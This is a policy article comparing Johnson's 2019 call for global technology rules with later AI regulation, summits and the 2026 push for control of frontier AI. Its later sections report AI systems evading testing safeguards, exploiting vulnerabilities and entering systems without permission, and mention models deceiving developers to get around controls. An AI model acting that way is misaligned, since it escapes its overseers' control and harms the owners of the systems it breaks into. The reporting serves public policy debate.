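1. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject from strongest to weakest.
2. Ofqual's model predicted how many of each grade the school should get, using its results in that subject over the previous three years and the earlier exam results of its students.
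3. The model handed out those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

If a school's record suggested that one student would fail, the lowest-ranked student could fail, whatever grade the teacher had estimated. For small classes, the model relied less on past results, and for the smallest it used only the teachers' estimates. This helped private schools, which have more small classes. The proportion of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensives.

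On 13 August, students learned that 39.1% of A-level grades were lower than their teachers' estimates, usually by one grade. Johnson called the results "robust" and "dependable". Students could appeal only through their schools, and mainly on the grounds that someone had used the wrong data or made a procedural mistake. A brilliant student at a school with a poor record had no such grounds, because the model had worked as intended. She also had no mark to dispute, because the model did not use any of her work.

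The day before results came out, the government had promised that students could use their mock exam grades in an appeal. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. Two days later, after protests, pleas to politicians and threats of legal action, the government gave in and let students have the higher of their teacher's grade and the model's.

On 26 August Johnson told pupils in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. It was unfair to blame the algorithm, which had done roughly what ministers asked for by preventing grade inflation. People had chosen to prioritise that over individual students.

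#### A human somewhere in the process

Ofqual argued that the grades were not automated decisions, since teachers had supplied the rankings and exam board staff were involved. If that was right, the GDPR's protection did not apply. Johnson's phrase "only the machines" has the same weakness, because an organisation can usually point to a human involved in the process.

The police have also relied on a human check, which evidently failed in the case of Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton. In January 2026 officers arrested him for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. According to Wilding, a facial recognition search of old police photographs had suggested him as a match, and he spent ten hours in a cell. When he finally saw the picture of the suspect, the officers laughed at how little it looked like him. The force said its officers had made their own assessment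 before the arrest.

The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used software to help reject over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to consider a patient's extenuating circumstances. Cigna said the process sped up routine payments and did not deny anyone care.

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". An organisation that makes an important decision this way must tell the person affected and let them comment, get a human to intervene and contest it. But the Act also makes such decisions easier to take. The old rules banned them unless an exception applied, such as explicit consent. The Act mostly keeps that restriction for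 sensitive data, such as health records, but relaxes it for other data. A lender may therefore leave more mortgage decisions to software than before, provided it offers applicants these safeguards.

The EU has kept the older approach, and its Court of Justice strengthened it in December 2023. The court ruled that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, which makes it harder for a bank to avoid the rules by having a clerk approve whatever the computer suggests. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision with serious effects, including systems that judge creditworthiness, price health insurance or mark exams. The Act's rules for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. An explanation would have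 been of limited use to the students of 2020, because Ofqual published a long one on results day and it didn't change their grades.

### Private messages

Johnson was right that some countries already censored private conversations as they happened. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had shown that WeChat, China's main messaging app, blocked messages containing forbidden combinations of words for users with Chinese accounts. In July 2019 it reported that the app also blocked images. Johnson described software that deletes the "offending words", but WeChat's method is arguably worse because it blocks the whole message and notifies neither person.

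The British dispute is about whether the authorities can read private messages, not about deleting them. On 4 October 2019, ten days after the speech, Johnson's home secretary, Priti Patel, joined American and Australian ministers in asking Facebook not to extend end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company from reading messages, unless the authorities could still get access. They had serious concerns about child safety. Facebook had made 16.8 million reports of suspected child sexual abuse material in 2018, and an American child protection centre estimated that encryption would eliminate 12 million such reports.

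Critics answered that creating a way for police to read encrypted messages would also attract criminals and hostile governments. They also objected to the Online Safety Act 2023, which allows the regulator Ofcom to require services to look for child abuse material in private messages, because software that checks pictures against a list of abuse images would work just as well with a list of banned political cartoons. Ministers kept the power in the Act, but accepted that no technology could yet scan messages this way without weakening encryption, and said that Ofcom would not use the power until one could.

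In early 2025 newspapers reported that the government had secretly ordered Apple, under the Investigatory Powers Act, to provide access to encrypted data that customers around the world stored in its cloud. The Home Office would neither confirm nor deny this, but argued that investigators of terrorism and child abuse need such powers and can use them only with a warrant. Apple said it would never build a "backdoor", and in February 2025 it stopped offering its strongest encryption to new British users. In August American officials said Britain had backed down, but by October newspapers were reporting a second order, limited to British users' data.

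## Did the common global rules he asked for arrive?

Governments had already agreed on some common principles for AI when Johnson asked for them. In May 2019, 42 countries, including Britain, adopted the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The next month, at their summit in Osaka, leaders of the G20 group of large economies, which includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, welcomed principles that closely followed the OECD's.

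Both texts address Johnson's question about how to plead with an algorithm. Under them, a person harmed by an AI system's decision should be able to challenge it, using a plain explanation of the factors and logic behind it. Johnson mentioned neither text in his speech, although his predecessor, Theresa May, had been in Osaka less than three months earlier.

Johnson's principles would therefore have added less than he implied. They would have covered connected devices, synthetic biology and nanotechnology as well as AI. More countries might also have signed them, because the OECD and G20 texts together covered only 48 of the UN's 193 members. But neither text is legally binding, and Johnson did not ask for binding rules.

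### The missing summit

Johnson's London summit did not take place in 2020, and the government does not seem to have explained why. The pandemic is probably only part of the reason. Britain went into lockdown that March, and the UN climate conference it was due to host in Glasgow in 2020 was moved to November 2021. But in June 2020 Johnson hosted an online vaccine summit with more than 50 countries, and a summit on emerging technology would have worked at least as well by video.

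The nearest thing to the promised event was a two-day meeting in London in November 2021. Johnson had promised "the broadest possible coalition", but the attendees were representatives of "over 20 like-minded democratic countries" and people from the technology industry, according to the government's statement as chair, *Future Tech Forum* (2021). They discussed green technology, health data and harmful material online, and agreed to keep talking. They endorsed some general values and the idea that whatever is illegal offline should be illegal online, but the statement contains no common code and does not mention surveillance. Britain promised to publish a report and look into holding similar meetings.

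The chair's statement calls the forum "inaugural" and does not link it to Johnson's speech or to a summit planned for 2020. Johnson twice praised "freedom, openness and pluralism", and the forum's values included "freedom, open markets, pluralism". But ministers often use such phrases, so the similarity is weak evidence that anyone was keeping his promise.

A recommendation on the ethics of AI came closer to what Johnson had asked for. The 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted it less than a week before the forum. China and Britain were members, but the United States had left. The recommendation covers only AI and is not binding, but it is clearer on surveillance than anything Johnson proposed. Governments agreed in it that nobody should use AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes".

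In 2022 the government also backed a new AI Standards Hub, which helps British companies, researchers and campaigners take part in writing technical standards. Johnson could have cited a good example of why this matters. In the month of his speech, Huawei and other Chinese organisations proposed a new design for the internet to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets telecoms standards. Western governments, including Britain's, feared that it would give state-run internet providers much finer control over what people did online. Committees that few voters would have heard of considered the proposal, and it stalled.

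### Dowden's speech

In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, gave Britain's speech in the general debate. Like Johnson, he covered other world problems briefly and spent most of the speech on technology, but the only technology he discussed was AI. Dowden had been the minister for digital policy for most of 2020. He mentioned neither Johnson's speech nor the missing summit, according to the text on the United Nations website.

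Unlike Johnson, Dowden said almost nothing about surveillance. He listed dangers that AI already posed, such as teenagers hacking bank accounts, criminals fooling voters with fake videos, and finally "even states suppressing their peoples". He then turned to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and said that its main risks would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". People might use a system to do harm, it might cause an accident, or it might pursue aims its makers did not intend. He announced that a British summit would consider biological attacks, cyberattacks and "the danger of losing control of the machines themselves".

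Since 2019, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dowden quoted the statement to answer anyone who thought such warnings belonged in science fiction. Johnson had asked whether AI would bring care robots or terminators, while Dowden told the Assembly that governments would endanger their citizens if they ignored the experts.

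Johnson and Dowden both thought that governments had reacted too slowly to new technology, and neither wanted to hold it back. Dowden's plan was more practical, because he said who would check the companies. They "must not mark their own homework", he said, so a new government taskforce would test their models.

### Bletchley and the later summits

Britain held its summit that November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre outside London. All 28 governments there and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. The summit drew only a few more countries than the Future Tech Forum, but the signatories included China and the United States.

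The declaration's signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to identify the risks they shared, study them together and develop their own policies in response, but set no limits on what anyone could build. The summit's more lasting products were an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the British taskforce's successor, now called the AI Security Institute.

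Governments have met three times since, with changing groups of signatories:

- In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on defining severe risks. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks acceptable.
- In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain declined. Britain's government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.
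- In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration, including the United States, China and Britain. It relied on voluntary initiatives, so signing it cost them little.

Britain's refusal in Paris is evidence against a steady policy since Johnson's speech, because it came less than six years after he had asked the world for common principles. But Britain's stated objection, under a different prime minister, was that the text was too vague, which was also a fair criticism of Johnson's proposal.

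### Which rules have legal force?

The strongest international rules are in the EU's AI Act, which applies in all 27 member states and to foreign companies that sell there. It has rules on surveillance and automated decisions, and it also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written the first binding international treaty on AI. Britain, the EU and the United States signed it in September 2024. Five signatories, including at least three Council members, must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, and fewer than five had done so by the end of 2025. The treaty lets each country decide how to apply it to private companies.

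The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, but some states have passed laws of their own. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027.

China also has binding rules. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values". These rules build values into technology, as Johnson urged, but not the values he wanted, so his proposal needed more detail.

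The UN's own work is much broader and has less force. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, proposed by the United States, without a vote. The Assembly called on countries to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in line with human rights law. In 2025 it created a scientific panel to give all countries the same evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where they can discuss it, but neither can make rules.

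The UN has held talks on autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for a treaty by 2026. On 24 November 2026 he was still asking governments to start negotiating one, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The companies have also made many promises. In September 2026 Donald Trump brought together executives who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as focused mainly on self-regulation. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which came out of a meeting with King Charles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

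### Why control now leads the agenda

Dowden had described losing control of AI as a future danger. Three years later, on 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement in response to what AI systems had already done. In the statement, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they noted that capable systems had recently evaded testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and got into real-world systems without permission.

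Neither privacy rules nor laws against people misusing AI fully address an AI system that breaks into a computer without being told to. A regulator would want to know whether the company could have noticed sooner, whether it could stop the system, and whether anyone outside the company had checked.

The leaders wanted companies to be required to test models before release. They also wanted UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards and verify that companies met them. Britain, the United States and China were not among the original signatories.

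Emmanuel Macron, the French president, secured support from governments and companies for another statement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and describes the statement as open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

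Companies that signed the Paris Call promised to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them some room to decline it. The signatories want to share warnings of serious incidents and publish test results in a common format. The text does not mention surveillance, privacy or human rights.

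Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States took part in Macron's meeting but did not sign the statement, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Her article also covered criticism from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the statement was too weak. The statement contains no common limits on risk, so two companies could measure the same danger in the same way and still disagree about whether to release a model.

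Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres gave the UN's members a year to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The participants proposed shared regional pools of computer chips, so that poorer countries could build and test AI themselves. Johnson had touched on the same concern when he said that no country should miss out on technology.

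### Burnham's request and Johnson's

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". He worried most about AI that builds better AI with little or no human involvement. The AI Security Institute had written to him that current safety methods had "significant limitations", and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

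Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027, when Britain will hold the group's presidency. His plan, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), is broadly similar to Johnson's but differs in most details.

| | Johnson, 2019 | Burnham, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | All emerging technology | Frontier AI |
| Main danger | People use technology to watch, censor and judge others | AI improves itself beyond human control |
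| Central principle | Technology should reflect freedom, openness and pluralism | Humans must always keep control of AI |
| Openness | Designers reveal their ethical judgements | Developers reveal risks and report incidents quickly |
| Outside checks | "Government oversight", with no details | Independent experts check how developers manage risks |
| Standards | Democracies speak up in existing bodies | The AI Security Institute publishes proposals before the G20 meets in Miami |
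| Where to agree | A new summit in London in 2020 | The G20 summit in Manchester in 2027 |
| Legal force | Not stated | Not stated |

Burnham's request is narrower than Johnson's, so it is easier to carry out. An expert can check whether a developer reported an incident, but would struggle to check whether a product reflects pluralism. Unlike Johnson in 2019, Burnham also has an institute that already tests models, and £500 million in the latest Budget for purposes that include this testing.

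Johnson and Burnham share a view about who should be in charge. Johnson objected that academics, companies and standards groups were writing the rules of the future, and Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Johnson also worried, though, about what governments might do with technology. Burnham wants to keep AI away from "bad actors", but none of his four guardrails expressly limits how a government may use it on its own people.

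This omission probably makes agreement easier. Every government has a reason to fear an AI system that nobody controls, but many want the surveillance Johnson described. China could sign a declaration at Bletchley about catastrophic accidents but would be much less likely to sign one about Xinjiang. Britain might also hesitate over strict international limits on facial recognition while its police are buying more cameras.

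Burnham's main difficulty is the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are. The G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block or weaken the compact. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Plenty of principles, few obligations

Johnson's common principles arguably now exist, at least for AI. The Assembly he addressed has adopted a resolution without a vote, UNESCO's members have rejected mass surveillance by AI, and the G20 has accepted that people should be able to challenge a machine's decision. Voluntary texts like these can also lead to law by giving lawmakers a starting point. The EU based the AI Act's definition of an AI system on the OECD's, and the Council of Europe did the same in its treaty.

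These principles bind too few countries, which is the usual objection to them, but the number of countries is not the best measure for frontier AI. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and most of the American ones have to deal with both California's law and the EU's. The bigger weakness is in what those laws require. They make developers assess risks, publish plans and report incidents, but mostly let developers decide how much risk is too much.

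The objection is much stronger for surveillance, because the rules there need to bind governments, which have been reluctant to bind themselves. The EU's AI Act does not apply to national security, and countries need not apply the Council of Europe's treaty to it either. No court or inspector enforces UNESCO's recommendation against mass surveillance. When Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo challenged the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, they relied on the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights.
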